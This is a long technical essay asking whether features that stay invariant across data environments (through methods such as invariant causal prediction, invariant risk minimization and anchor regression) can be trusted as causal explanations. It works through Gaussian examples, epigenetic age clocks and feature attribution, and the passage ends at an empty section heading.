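# Can features that stay invariant across environments be trusted as explanations of a model?

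## What an invariant feature is and how it is found

Invariance-based feature selection methods compare data from several settings, such as hospitals, time periods or experimental conditions, and keep the features whose relation to an outcome stays the same in all of them. Statisticians developed these methods to look for causes when a randomized experiment isn't possible. Machine-learning researchers adopted the idea to train models that keep working when conditions change. People in both fields tend to treat the selected features as explanations, either of the outcome or of a trained model's predictions.

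### Why ordinary training absorbs unstable correlations

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the data and picks the model with the lowest average error. This method does not distinguish relations that will hold in new data from those that happen to hold in the training data. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues illustrate the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can therefore reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it will then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

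Now suppose the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in the first and 90% in the second. Cows and grass are strongly linked in both countries, but the strength of the link differs, while the shape of a cow stays the same. This difference identifies grass as a spurious feature, one whose relation to the outcome changes from setting to setting. Pooling the photographs hides the difference. In an equal mixture, grass appears behind 85% of the cows, and a model that uses it gains accuracy. For this reason, Arjovsky and colleagues object to the habit of shuffling data before training, which discards the record of where each example came from.

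Cases like the beach cow occur in real data. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on animal photographs from automatic cameras at ten places in the American Southwest. Its error was 19.06% on new photographs from those places and 41.04% on photographs from places it had never seen. Cropping the photographs to the animal lowered these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at new places, so scenery cannot be the only thing that changed between cameras.

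Larger models still had this problem in 2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about images, some of which contained a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 85% of ordinary questions but only 50% of those about synthetic images with such a cue. The team built the test from mistakes made by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and kept only cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points. The gap therefore shows how much a misleading cue can reduce accuracy, but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

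In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) give a more reassuring estimate of how often backgrounds cause errors. They tested CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, on objects edited into 20 kinds of background. Accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, ranging from almost no loss for some kinds of object to more than 50 points for others. But they attributed only 9.1% of CLIP's errors to the background on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of ordinary photographs.

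### Environments, parents and invariant sets

An environment is a setting in which data were collected, with its own distribution of features and outcome. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the examples of ten countries and of successive blocks of time in an economic series. The analyst has to know which environment each data point came from. Here e stands for an environment, Y for the outcome, X = (X1, ..., Xp) for the features, and P_e for the joint distribution of X and Y in e.

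The causal terms need a model of how the data arise. A structural equation model writes each variable as a function of its direct causes plus a noise term, with the noise terms independent of one another. For the outcome it reads

Y = f(X_PA(Y), U),

where U is the noise. The variables in PA(Y) are the parents of Y, its direct causes: they enter the mechanism that produces Y. The descendants of Y, written DE(Y), are the variables that Y influences, directly or through others. A symptom is a descendant of the disease.

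An intervention replaces one or more of the equations. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) distinguishes do-interventions, which fix a variable at a chosen value, from noise interventions, which keep the equation but rescale or shift its noise. Each intervention yields a new environment, usually one that nobody designed. For example, a second hospital with older patients and a better scanner differs from the first by interventions of unknown kind on unknown variables. Peters and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing what kind of interventions occurred or which variables they affected.

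A set of features S is invariant if, for features in S with given values, the outcome has the same distribution in every environment:

P_e(Y | X_S) is the same for all e.

Put differently, someone who knows the features in S learns nothing more about Y from being told the environment. Patel (2026) proves in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that his version of the criterion is equivalent to this conditional independence of Y and the environment given S. The proof requires the environments to cover the same feature values. If patients over 80 appear in only one hospital, no comparison can show whether their outcomes would follow the same rule in another.

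Invariance is a property of a set of features, not of each feature in it, as Patel states explicitly. For example, a disease may depend on age and smoking, and two hospitals may have patients who smoke at different rates. Age and smoking together form an invariant set, but age alone does not, even though it is a parent of the disease, because the risk for a 60-year-old differs between the hospitals when smoking is left out. The phrase "invariant feature" is shorthand for a feature that some method reports as belonging to an invariant set.

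### An example with three variables

The following is a calculation made for this text, with the same causal order as an example in Arjovsky and colleagues. Every variable is Gaussian with mean zero:

- X1 has variance s².
- Y = X1 + noise of variance 1.
- X2 = Y + noise of variance t².

So X1 is the only parent of Y, and X2 is a descendant of Y. For example, X1 could be exposure to a toxin, Y the resulting damage, and X2 an imperfect test of that damage. Environment 1 has s² = 1 and t² = 1. Environment 2 has s² = 4 and t² = 1/4, so exposure varies more there and the test is more precise. Both changes are noise interventions that leave the equation for Y unchanged.

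The slope of the regression of Y on X1 alone is 1 whatever the variances are. On X2 alone it is (s² + 1) / (s² + 1 + t²). On both features the coefficients are t² / (1 + t²) for X1 and 1 / (1 + t²) for X2. With the numbers filled in:

| Features used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | mean 0, variance 2 | mean 0, variance 5 | No |
| X1 | slope 1, residual variance 1 | slope 1, residual variance 1 | Yes |
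| X2 | slope 0.67, residual variance 0.67 | slope 0.95, residual variance 0.24 | No |
| X1 and X2 | slopes (0.5, 0.5), residual variance 0.5 | slopes (0.2, 0.8), residual variance 0.2 | No |

With Gaussian variables of mean zero, the slopes and the residual variance determine the whole conditional distribution of Y, so the table shows that only {X1} is invariant. The set in the last row is not invariant, although it contains X1, because the test is more precise in environment 2, and the best predictor there puts more weight on the test result and less on exposure.

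ERM on an equal mixture of the two environments gives coefficients of about 0.38 for X1 and 0.62 for X2. Its average squared error is 0.38, against 1 for the invariant predictor, which uses X1 alone. Excluding the spurious feature X2 for the sake of invariance therefore makes predictions less accurate on this data. But in a third environment with a poor test, t² = 9, the pooled model's squared error rises to about 3.6, while the invariant predictor's stays at 1. The two errors are equal at t² = 2.25.

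### Two ways to look for invariance

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the procedure of Peters and colleagues, tests every subset of a set of named features for invariance and returns the features common to all subsets that pass. In the example there are four subsets, and with enough data only {X1} passes, so ICP returns X1. In yeast data, the activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in experiments that knocked out other genes than in undisturbed cells, which rules out the empty set. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the set holding only that gene passes. ICP is cautious by design, and when many subsets pass, they may have no features in common. If the test is valid and an invariant set of causes exists, the probability that ICP returns a feature outside that set is at most the test's chosen error rate. *Bayesian Environment Invariant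 Regression* (2026) recasts the search in Bayesian terms and also relies on differences between environments to single out the right set.

Searching for a subset of named features makes little sense for photographs, because no single pixel causes a picture to show a cow and thousands of pixels have too many subsets to search. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, therefore learns a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw input into new features, together with a predictor w on top of it. It selects the pair with the lowest total error over the training environments, on the condition that w is the best possible predictor on top of Φ in each environment separately. In the three-variable example, the representation that keeps X1 and drops X2 meets this condition with w = 1, but one that keeps both fails because the best weights are (0.5, 0.5)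 in environment 1 and (0.2, 0.8) in environment 2. In practice, people train with IRMv1, which replaces the condition with a penalty on a gradient. The result is a trained model rather than a list of features, so finding out which parts of the input it relies on takes further work.

The two methods also ask for different amounts of sameness. ICP compares the whole conditional distribution of Y, while for the usual error measures IRM's condition concerns only its mean:

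E_e[Y | Φ(X)] is the same for all e.

Patel notes that IRM's condition on the mean is strictly weaker than ICP's condition on the residual distribution. The empty set in the table is an example. The mean of Y is 0 in both environments, so a representation that discards everything satisfies IRM's condition, and IRM avoids it only because its error is large. ICP rejects the empty set because the variance of Y changes from 2 to 5. The weaker condition is useful when the noise in Y differs between environments, as in the original example of Arjovsky and colleagues. Comparing residual distributions then rejects even the true parent, but the parent still satisfies IRM's condition because the mean of Y given the parent stays the same.

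### Why invariance points to causes

Both methods rest on the proposition that the parents of Y form an invariant set if no environment intervenes on the mechanism of Y. By assumption, the function f and the distribution of the noise U are the same in every environment, and U is independent of the parents. When the parents take the value x, the outcome is f(x, U), so its distribution depends only on x, f and the distribution of U, and is the same in every environment. In the example, Y given X1 = x is Gaussian with mean x and variance 1, whatever values s² and t² take.

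If this assumption is violated, even the parents of Y can fail the check. This can happen when a hospital adopts a looser definition of the disease, which changes the mechanism of Y. An unmeasured common cause of Y and one of its parents can also spoil the result, because the noise is then no longer independent of the parents. Peters and colleagues consider the assumption of no interventions on Y "often verifiable in many applications". That seems fair for a laboratory where someone chose what to disturb, but less so for records that several institutions kept for their own purposes.

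Bühlmann traces the idea that causes lead to invariance to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. He credits ICP with the reverse step, inferring causes from observed invariance, which is harder to justify. The proposition lets an analyst rule out any set that is not invariant, but a set that is invariant is only a candidate for the full set of parents. In the three-variable example one candidate remains, so {X1} must be the parent set, provided that neither environment changed the mechanism of Y and that the data include every parent. With more variables, several candidates usually remain, and some can contain effects of Y. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes invariant sets that include children of Y (its direct effects) that no intervention manipulates.

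Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all environments that valid interventions could produce, including ones nobody has observed, if and only if it uses only the parents of Y. Two hospitals are a very small sample of those environments, and how many wrong candidates they eliminate depends on what differs between them.

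## Deciding what the feature is supposed to explain

Whether a wrong candidate feature does harm depends on what the analyst claims about it. A hospital that wants to predict a disease can use a feature that is an effect of the disease, such as a symptom, as long as it still tracks the disease at the next hospital. That feature isn't good enough for preventing the disease, because treating a symptom may leave the disease unchanged. The analyst should therefore decide what the feature has to explain before running any method.

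### Three claims and the evidence for each

People who report an invariant feature usually mean one of three things:

- Stable prediction: the feature, together with the others in its set, will predict the outcome in the same way in new environments.
- Causation: changing the feature in the world would change the outcome.
- Reliance: a particular trained model uses the feature to make its predictions.

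Showing that a feature predicts stably requires testing it in environments that were not used to choose it, and the result extends only to similar environments. Showing that the feature causes the outcome requires intervening on it, or making assumptions strong enough to replace an intervention. Bühlmann reports that invariant causal prediction (ICP) flagged eight cause-and-effect pairs among 6,170 yeast genes, and that gene-deletion experiments confirmed a strong effect in six. To test whether the model relies on the feature, one changes the feature in the model's input and checks whether the output changes. This requires no data on the outcome, because reliance is a property of the model alone.

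In the three-variable example, where exposure X1 causes damage Y and an imperfect test X2 measures the damage, one claim can be true of a feature while the others are false. If a technician's mistake adds one unit to a patient's test reading, the pooled model's prediction rises by 0.62 and the damage stays the same. The model relies on X2, although X2 causes nothing here and its relation to the damage differs between the two environments. A model trained on the test alone ignores exposure, even though exposure causes the damage and predicts it stably.

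A feature can also predict stably without being a cause. Suppose both hospitals use the same test (t² = 1) and differ only in how much exposure varies (s² = 1 and s² = 4). The coefficients in the regression on both features depend on t² but not on s², so they are 0.5 and 0.5 in each hospital. The residual variance is 0.5 in each, half that of exposure alone. The set {X1, X2} is now invariant, even though changing a test reading still would not change the damage.

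Finally, a cause can be an unstable predictor. In the earlier example, age is a direct cause of the disease, but it fails the invariance test when the analyst leaves out smoking.

### Correlation, regression, invariance, causation

Bühlmann ranks four kinds of association between a feature and an outcome, from weakest to strongest, as marginal correlation, regression relevance, invariance and causation. Marginal correlation means only that the two vary together when one ignores everything else. Regression relevance means that the feature keeps a nonzero coefficient when the regression includes the other features. The causes are among the regression-relevant features under an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel so exactly that they hide a dependence.

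We can add a fourth variable to the example, toxin residue on a worker's clothes, which depends on exposure and doesn't affect the damage. The residue correlates with the damage, but its coefficient drops to zero once the regression includes exposure. The test result keeps a nonzero coefficient even then. It also correlates with the damage more strongly than exposure does in both of the original environments (0.82 against 0.71 in the first, 0.98 against 0.89 in the second), so a ranking by correlation puts the effect above the cause. Only the comparison between environments removes the test result, and only if the test's precision differs between them.

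Each step up also has its own requirements. Regression requires measurements of the other features, and invariance requires several environments. Moving from invariance to causation requires that the environments vary enough to rule out every other set of features, and that no environment acts directly on the outcome.

For cases where that last condition fails, Bühlmann proposes what he calls a "diluted form of causality". Suppose the environments do act on Y directly, or on a hidden common cause of Y and the features. The causal coefficients are then generally impossible to recover from the data. A method named anchor regression looks instead for coefficients b that minimize

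E[(R − E[R | A])²] + γ E[(E[R | A])²], where R = Y − Xᵀb.

Here R is the prediction error, A records the environment, and all variables have mean zero. The left-hand term measures the part of the error that the environment does not predict, and the right-hand term measures the rest. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. A larger γ more heavily penalizes errors that differ systematically between environments. Bühlmann calls a feature diluted causal if its coefficient stays nonzero as γ grows without limit.

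For linear models, the objective equals the worst expected squared error over a class of shifts that point in the same directions as the differences already observed, with γ setting their maximum strength. If the hospitals in the data differ in their patients' ages, the method protects against a shift to still older patients at a third hospital, but not against a new scanner. Diluted causality is therefore a claim of stable prediction, and Bühlmann describes it as "a certain shift invariance".

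Anchor regression may still help find causes. In 100 simulated data sets, two of ten features drove the outcome, while a hidden variable and the environment also affected it. A nonlinear version of anchor regression ranked the two true drivers clearly better than a standard random forest did. This result is encouraging, but the simulated environments acted through linear shifts, which suit the method. ICP also keeps a weaker guarantee when hidden common causes exist. Under faithfulness, with the chosen probability, every feature it returns is a direct or indirect cause of Y.

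### The philosophical case for reading invariance as mechanism

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), a co-author of invariant risk minimization (IRM), makes a much bolder case for invariance. The paper argues that the truth of a statement should be judged by whether it holds across relevant changes of environment, not by its probability under a single distribution. A false statement that appears a million times in a text corpus is still false, even though it becomes probable for a model trained on that corpus.

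The argument draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defined an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. In special relativity, the length of a rod depends on how fast the observer moves relative to it, while the space-time interval between two events is the same for every observer in uniform motion. Physicists therefore treat the interval as part of the world and the length as partly a product of the viewpoint. Lopez-Paz also cites Augustin-Jean Fresnel, who derived equations for reflected and refracted light in the belief that light travels through a mechanical ether. Physicists later gave up the ether, but the equations survived within James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. On this view, the lasting discoveries of science are relations between things.

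The most persuasive reason to read an invariant relation as a mechanism is practical. A belief that works in only one setting is a poor guide to action, but if it works in many, its success probably comes from something in the world. Similarly, when a relation holds through many unrelated changes of circumstance, a fixed mechanism explains this better than luck does.

However, the argument doesn't support reading the feature as a cause of the outcome, because a mechanism can run from the outcome to the feature. In the two hospitals that share a test, the relation of damage to exposure and test result is invariant because the mechanisms by which exposure causes damage and damage shows up on the test both stay fixed. Lopez-Paz would be right to infer a mechanism behind the test result, but an analyst who concluded that the test result produces the damage would have the direction wrong. The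 examples from physics don't show which variable in a data set produces which, since they concern which quantities and relations are real.

Lopez-Paz also quotes the philosopher James Woodward, for whom a generalization is causal if and only if it is invariant "under some appropriate set of interventions", meaning changes to the supposed cause that could affect the outcome only through that cause. Comparing two hospitals that use the same test involves no intervention on the test reading. If someone sets the reading by hand to try to control the outcome, the reading no longer carries information about the damage, and the best coefficients change from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), even though they were invariant across the hospitals.

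It is also hard to decide which transformations are "admissible". In relativity, a well-tested theory specifies them, but a data analyst has only a handful of environments and no such theory. Lopez-Paz concedes this, citing the philosopher Federica Russo's remark that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments. Nozick's answer was that scientists revise their facts and their list of transformations together, using each to correct the other. That is a plausible account of how physics developed over centuries, but it can't justify trusting a feature that someone has just selected using data from two hospitals.

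The procedure Lopez-Paz sketches for language models has the same difficulty. The model would answer a question from several perspectives, such as those of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist, and keep what the answers have in common. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that these perspectives are not independent sources, so they can't expose an error that runs through the model's whole training corpus.

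In the paper's worked example, Lopez-Paz takes the original three-variable system of Arjovsky and colleagues and concludes that the invariant thing is a mechanism. But in that system the noise in Y changes between environments, so only the average response to X1 is invariant. By Woodward's standard, a claim of invariance is incomplete without a statement of the changes under which the relation holds. The claim should also specify which part of the relation holds.

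### Age prediction: stable features that cannot be causes

Research on aging offers a real case in which stable features can't cause the outcome they predict. Methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, changes in pattern as people age. The geneticist Steve Horvath built a widely used "epigenetic clock", a linear model that predicts chronological age from methylation at selected DNA sites, and trained it on many tissues at once. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) suggest that this training favored sites whose relation to age is similar across tissues, which would help explain why the clock works well on new data. They infer this from the clock's design and track record and do not test methylation themselves. The clock does less well on some ethnic groups that were missing from its training data.

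Even if the relation were perfectly invariant across tissues, methylation would not be a cause of chronological age, which is the time since a person's birth and can't be changed by altering their DNA methylation. As Paul and colleagues point out, the plausible causal direction is from age to methylation, so the selected sites are consequences of aging or of processes that accompany it.

If the structural equation for the outcome is read to mean that some of the measured features produce Y, it fails for chronological age, because no molecular feature is part of the mechanism that produces age. Age therefore has no causal parents among the features. Paul and colleagues write that within an assumed structural model an invariant subset "can be interpreted as the set of causal parents". This is a stronger claim than the result they cite from Bühlmann, which shows only that the set of causal parents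 is invariant. Their conclusion about age holds and doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

A constructed example shows how the error could arise. Suppose a methylation score M equals age plus noise with a standard deviation of 4 years, and two groups of people have the same average age and the same spread of ages. The relation of age to M is then identical in both groups, so {M} is invariant. The empty set is also invariant, because the distribution of age is the same in both groups. The two sets share no feature, so ICP correctly returns none. An analyst who picks the most predictive invariant set would choose M.

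Suppose now that the standard deviation of age is 20 years in one group and 15 in the other. The variance of age differs a lot (400 against 225), so the empty set fails. The regression of age on M hardly changes (the slopes are 0.96 and 0.93, and the residual variances are 15.4 and 14.9). With about a hundred people per group, a test would usually reject the empty set and accept {M}, so ICP would name methylation as a cause of age. ICP's guarantee against such errors doesn't apply here, because recruiting people of different ages is a direct intervention on Y. With unlimited data, both sets would fail and ICP would again report nothing.

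Paul and colleagues trained a neural network to predict age from gene activity in mice, instead of methylation, while a competing network tried to recover attributes such as the tissue from the first network's internal representation. A filter at the input switched individual genes on or off, so the final model could not rely on any gene the filter had removed. The retained genes often belonged to pathways that biologists already associate with aging, including the repair of damaged proteins and the response to DNA damage. Paul and colleagues take this as support that the selection is biologically plausible. It reasonably supports a link with aging, but genes that merely respond to aging would show the same pattern.

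Some of the confusion arises because the outcome changes halfway through the argument. Researchers train a clock on chronological age and then read its output as biological age, an unobserved state of the body that drugs or habits might alter. Molecular features could well cause that state, but the training data contain no measurements of it, so the clock's stability is not direct evidence that they do. Paul and colleagues cite work by Ying and colleagues, who used inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment to look for methylation sites that influence aging-related traits. Existing clocks contained no more of these sites than expected by chance. By this measure, how well a site predicts age is a poor guide to whether it influences how people age.

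### How people read explanations

Readers of an explanation can easily confuse reliance with causation. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people without technical training about AI predictions in four tasks, covering health, safety, finance and education, and asked them to select and sort cards showing twelve forms of explanation. One form was feature attribution, which scores each feature's importance to a prediction. Jin and colleagues found it easy to understand, but they list "illusion of causality" and confirmation bias as drawbacks, and advise designers to warn users about the illusion. Because the study used mock-ups and a small group, it is better evidence that people make this mistake than of how common it is. It also leaves open whether scientists and doctors make the same mistake.

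The misreading is understandable. Jin and colleagues cite Tim Miller's review of the social science of explanation, which found that people prefer causal explanations and tend to ask what would have happened if something had been different. Many users also want an explanation so that they can act on it. In one example from *EUCA*, a house seller consults an explanation of a predicted price to raise the value of her property. If the model relies on a feature that merely accompanies expensive houses, changing that feature will raise the predicted price but may not affect what a buyer pays.

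Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, give the same warning to scientists. They extend a method called integrated gradients, which starts from a baseline input x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. Along the way it adds up how sensitive the model's output f is to each feature. The attribution of feature i is

φ_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

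and the attributions of all features sum to f(x) − f(x′). The formula contains the model and two inputs. The outcome Y appears nowhere in it, so a high attribution can't by itself be evidence about what produces Y.

Suppose a patient in the three-variable example has exposure X1 = 1 and test reading X2 = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. For the pooled model, exposure receives an attribution of 0.38 and the test reading 1.85. The second attribution is correct about the model, because resetting the reading to zero would lower the prediction by 1.85, but doing so would not lower the damage.

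Janizek and colleagues describe a scientist who trains a neural network on biological data to learn about the underlying process. If the network learns a relation confounded by a common cause, the attributions will reproduce the confounding. Their method measures interactions, the joint effect of two features on the output. They write that these are "causal with respect to the model", but not necessarily with respect to the process that generated the data.

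Their study of cancer drugs shows how to go beyond explaining the model. They trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how leukemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, and found that it had learned a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin. This was a finding about the network, so to learn whether the drugs themselves interact this way, they checked external data, which matched what the network had learned.

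Some questions are only about what the model relies on. Janizek and colleagues also consider a loan applicant who wants to know why a lender's model turned her down. The model's output decided her case, so a correct account of the features it used answers her question, even if those features don't influence whether people repay their loans.

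## Choosing environments that can expose the wrong features

Comparing environments rules out a wrong feature only if the environments differ in a way that changes the feature's relation to the outcome. If two hospitals use the same test, adding more patients from those hospitals will not reveal that the test result is an effect of the damage rather than a cause. An analyst therefore has to judge whether the environments differ in the right way before asking whether there is enough data.

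### Which sets pass

With suitable environments, as Patel proves, a set of features S is invariant exactly when it contains every parent of Y and no descendant of Y:

S is invariant if and only if PA(Y) ⊆ S and S ∩ DE(Y) = ∅.

The environments are suitable if they meet three conditions:

- No environment changes the mechanism of Y.
- The environments disturb the descendants. For every set that contains a descendant of Y, the distribution of Y given that set differs between at least two environments.
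- The environments disturb the parents. For every set that lacks a parent of Y, the distribution of Y given that set differs between at least two environments.

Patel also assumes independent noise terms, which rules out hidden common causes.

The conditions on descendants and parents come close to assuming the conclusion, and Patel acknowledges that they state what the environments must reveal without deriving it from anything weaker. But they still show what mistake to expect from each gap in the data. Patel also gives more concrete versions. For each descendant, some environment should intervene on a mechanism along a path from Y to that descendant. For each parent, some environment should shift its distribution given the other parents, and the effects of the shift must not cancel out.

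Even with ideal environments, the parents of Y are rarely the only invariant set, because adding a non-descendant of Y to them gives another invariant set. Once the parents are fixed, Y varies only because of its own noise U, which is independent of all the other noise terms and affects other variables only through Y. A variable that is not downstream of Y therefore carries no additional information about U, so adding it to the parents doesn't change the distribution of Y in any environment. Since that distribution was already the same in every environment, the larger set is also invariant.

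The toxin residue on a worker's clothes is a harmless non-descendant, so exposure and residue together form an invariant set, even if one factory washes its work clothes more often. With ten such variables there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 invariant sets, and only one of them is the parent set. In Patel's simulations with eight random models, the test accepted 92% to 100% of the sets that added one non-descendant to the parents.

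The parent set can still be recognized because it is the smallest invariant set and the intersection of all invariant sets. It is also the only invariant set that loses invariance whichever single feature is removed. For example, a set that contains the residue stays invariant when the residue is removed, but not when exposure is. These properties hold only if the environments disturb both the parents and the descendants.

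### Hospitals that differ in only one respect

In the three-variable example, s² is the variance of exposure X1, and t² is the variance of the noise in the test result X2. The original two environments differed in both variances, which left {X1} as the only invariant set. The following table shows what happens with unlimited data when the hospitals do not differ in both variances.

| What differs | Sets that pass | ICP reports | Best-predicting set that passes |
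|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (s² = 1 and 4, t² = 1) | {X1}, {X1, X2} | X1 | {X1, X2} |
| Test precision (s² = 1, t² = 1 and 1/4) | empty set, {X1} | nothing | {X1} |
| Both | {X1} | X1 | {X1} |
| Neither | all four | nothing | {X1, X2} |

When only exposure differs, nothing disturbs the descendant X2, so {X1, X2} also passes, as it did for the earlier pair of hospitals that shared a test. Because this set predicts better than exposure alone, an analyst who picks the best-predicting invariant set will report an effect as a cause. The mistake also reduces accuracy at a third hospital with a poor test (t² = 9), where the predictor that uses both features has a squared error of 2.5, compared with 1 for exposure alone. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) gives the right answer because it keeps only the features that all passing sets share.

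When the hospitals differ only in the test's precision, the parent's distribution is the same in both. The damage then has variance 2 in both hospitals, so the empty set counts as invariant and ICP reports no features. Choosing the invariant set that predicts best happens to give the right answer here.

Both selection rules can therefore fail. ICP misses causes when the environments are too similar, and picking the best predictor can name false causes. Bühlmann notes that ICP's guarantee against false causes holds even if the supposed environments do not differ at all. Recovering all the causes requires much larger differences, and he and his colleagues could prove full recovery only where the environments perturb essentially every variable.

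Environments that each differ from a baseline in only one way can together expose the wrong features. If a second hospital differs from the first in exposure and a third differs from the first in test precision, only {X1} passes the invariance test across all three. An analyst who can choose where to collect data should therefore list the suspected causes and effects, and look for an environment that disturbs each one.

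### Changes that cancel

An environment can change a parent without detectably changing the outcome. In Patel's example, the mechanism saturates because damage has a ceiling. If both hospitals treat mostly workers with very high exposure, almost everyone is at the ceiling whether or not they smoke. The hospitals' smoking rates can then differ widely without affecting the damage, and a feature set that omits smoking still passes the invariance test.

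Patel measured the consequences by simulating environments that disturbed the parents fully, weakly or not enough to identify them. The overlap between the features in the intersection and the true parents, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.41 to 0.15 and then to 0.03. The intersection shrank toward the empty set rather than filling with wrong features. Selecting features by their association with the outcome, without any invariance test, gave an overlap of 0.62 in the first case and 0.57 in the last. That stability doesn't help identify causes, because association doesn't distinguish causes from effects.

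Methods that compare only the mean of Y, such as invariant risk minimization (IRM), are more vulnerable to cancellation. Suppose one hospital has s² = 1 and t² = 1/2, and another has s² = 4 and t² = 5/4, so exposure varies more and the test is less precise in the second. The slope of Y on the test result alone is 2/2.5 = 0.8 in the first hospital and 5/6.25 = 0.8 in the second. ICP rejects {X2} because the residual variance differs (0.4 and 1.0). But {X2} satisfies IRM's condition, and its average squared error is 0.7, compared with 1 for exposure, so IRM selects the test result over the true cause. The parent and the descendant both changed between the hospitals, but the changes offset each other. Patel notes that data can't confirm the absence of cancellation, so an analyst has to argue for it from subject knowledge.

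### Hidden common causes

Unrecorded variables can break the link between parents and invariance even when the environments are diverse. Long working hours, for instance, might raise a worker's exposure and, through fatigue, also raise the damage directly. Let H stand for the unrecorded hours, with variance 1, and let

X1 = H + noise of variance s², and Y = X1 + H + noise.

One more unit of exposure always causes one more unit of damage. But the slope of Y on X1 is 1 + 1/(1 + s²), because workers with high exposure also tend to work long hours. The slope is 1.5 in a hospital with s² = 1 and 1.2 in one with s² = 4, so {X1} fails the invariance check even though exposure is a cause. No other set passes either, so the analyst can at least tell that something is wrong.

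There is no such warning if the hospitals differ only in the precision of their tests. The slope is 1.5 in both, so {X1} passes. Exposure is a cause, but the invariant coefficient overstates its effect by half. An employer who lowers exposure by one unit will reduce the damage by 1, not 1.5.

A hidden cause can also make a non-descendant harmful. Suppose frailty, which nobody measured, raises both the damage and the number of sick days a worker took in the year before the exposure. Sick days neither cause the damage nor result from it, but they carry information about frailty, which is now part of the noise in Y. The proof that non-descendants add nothing therefore no longer applies. If frailty accounts for half of the noise variance of 1, and sick days equal frailty plus separate noise of variance 1/2, adding sick days to exposure lowers the residual variance from 1 to 0.75. As long as the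 hospitals have equally frail workers and the same sick-leave rules, this larger set is invariant and predicts best. Including a hospital region with stricter sick-leave rules would break the invariance and show that sick days don't belong in the set.

### Environments that act on the outcome

Invariance methods fail in a more basic way when an environment changes how the outcome arises. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) gives the example of predicting pneumonia diagnoses from chest X-rays in hospitals that apply different diagnostic criteria. Two patients with the same lungs can then receive different diagnoses at different hospitals, and in general no representation of the X-ray makes the diagnosis independent of the hospital.

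Slavutsky and Blei give up on invariance and model the difference between hospitals explicitly. Each environment e receives its own random shift γ_e, and the expected outcome is

E[Y | x, γ_e] = g(β·f(x) + γ_e), with γ_e drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².

f is a neural network that all environments share, β is a vector of weights, and g converts the sum to the scale of the outcome, such as a probability. Training fits f, β and σ together by maximizing the likelihood of the data, averaged over the possible shifts. A new hospital's shift is unknown, so the prediction also averages over the possible shifts. For normally distributed outcomes and for the usual models of yes-or-no outcomes, the best guess depends only on β·f(x).

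This approach aims for a low average error over new environments from the same population. In a simulation where the environment added a shift to the outcome, its error was close to the lowest possible, while ordinary training and the invariance methods did worse as the shift grew. When the environment also changed the strength of the cause's effect, it still did better than the other methods, but its error was further from the lowest possible. On four tasks that involved predicting whether a molecule is active in a laboratory test, its accuracy was 2 to 14 percentage points above the next best method. These gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because on two of the tasks its accuracy was identical to three decimals in every repetition, which would also happen if the model gave every molecule the same answer. Its predicted probabilities were also better calibrated on all four tasks.

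The features in f need not be causes. In the simulation, one feature was only a noisy copy of the environment's shift and had no effect on the outcome, but the best predictor uses it because it indicates what kind of environment a case comes from. The fitted σ is more informative for explanation. If the model predicts well only with a large σ, this suggests that the environments affect the outcome beyond what the features explain, and that a search for invariant sets would rest on a false assumption.

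A different reply keeps part of the invariance. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, split the probability of each class y into a rule that all environments share and a quantity that varies:

P_e(Y = y | X_S = x) = ρ_y(x, ψ_e(x)).

The function ρ_y is the same everywhere, so labeled training data can determine it. The function ψ_e changes with the environment but doesn't involve the label, so unlabeled data from the new environment is enough to estimate it.

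This is possible when Y has an effect with a stable mechanism. Suppose that in every hospital, among people with a given exposure, a blood test averages 10 in those with a disease and 2 in those without. At a new hospital that has no diagnoses yet, the test averages 4 among people with this exposure. If p is the share who have the disease, then 10p + 2(1 − p) = 4, so p = 25%. The calculation works no matter how the link from exposure to disease has changed. It also works if the disease has an unmeasured cause, as long as that cause doesn't also affect the blood test. With L classes instead of two, it needs L − 1 such effects.

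Goddard and Xiang report that their classifier consistently beat the methods they compared it with, both on simulated data and on measurements from a physical optical system with controlled interventions. But the method relies on a stable effect of Y, while finding the parents of Y requires environments that disturb its effects. A feature that the method selects may therefore be useful because it is an effect of Y rather than a cause.

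The method also doesn't obviously cover the hospital with a looser definition of the disease. That definition adds milder cases to the diagnosed group, so the group's average test result falls below 10 and the calculation gives a wrong share. The method suits cases where the risk itself changes, for example because people in one region have received a vaccine.

### Feature ranges that do not overlap

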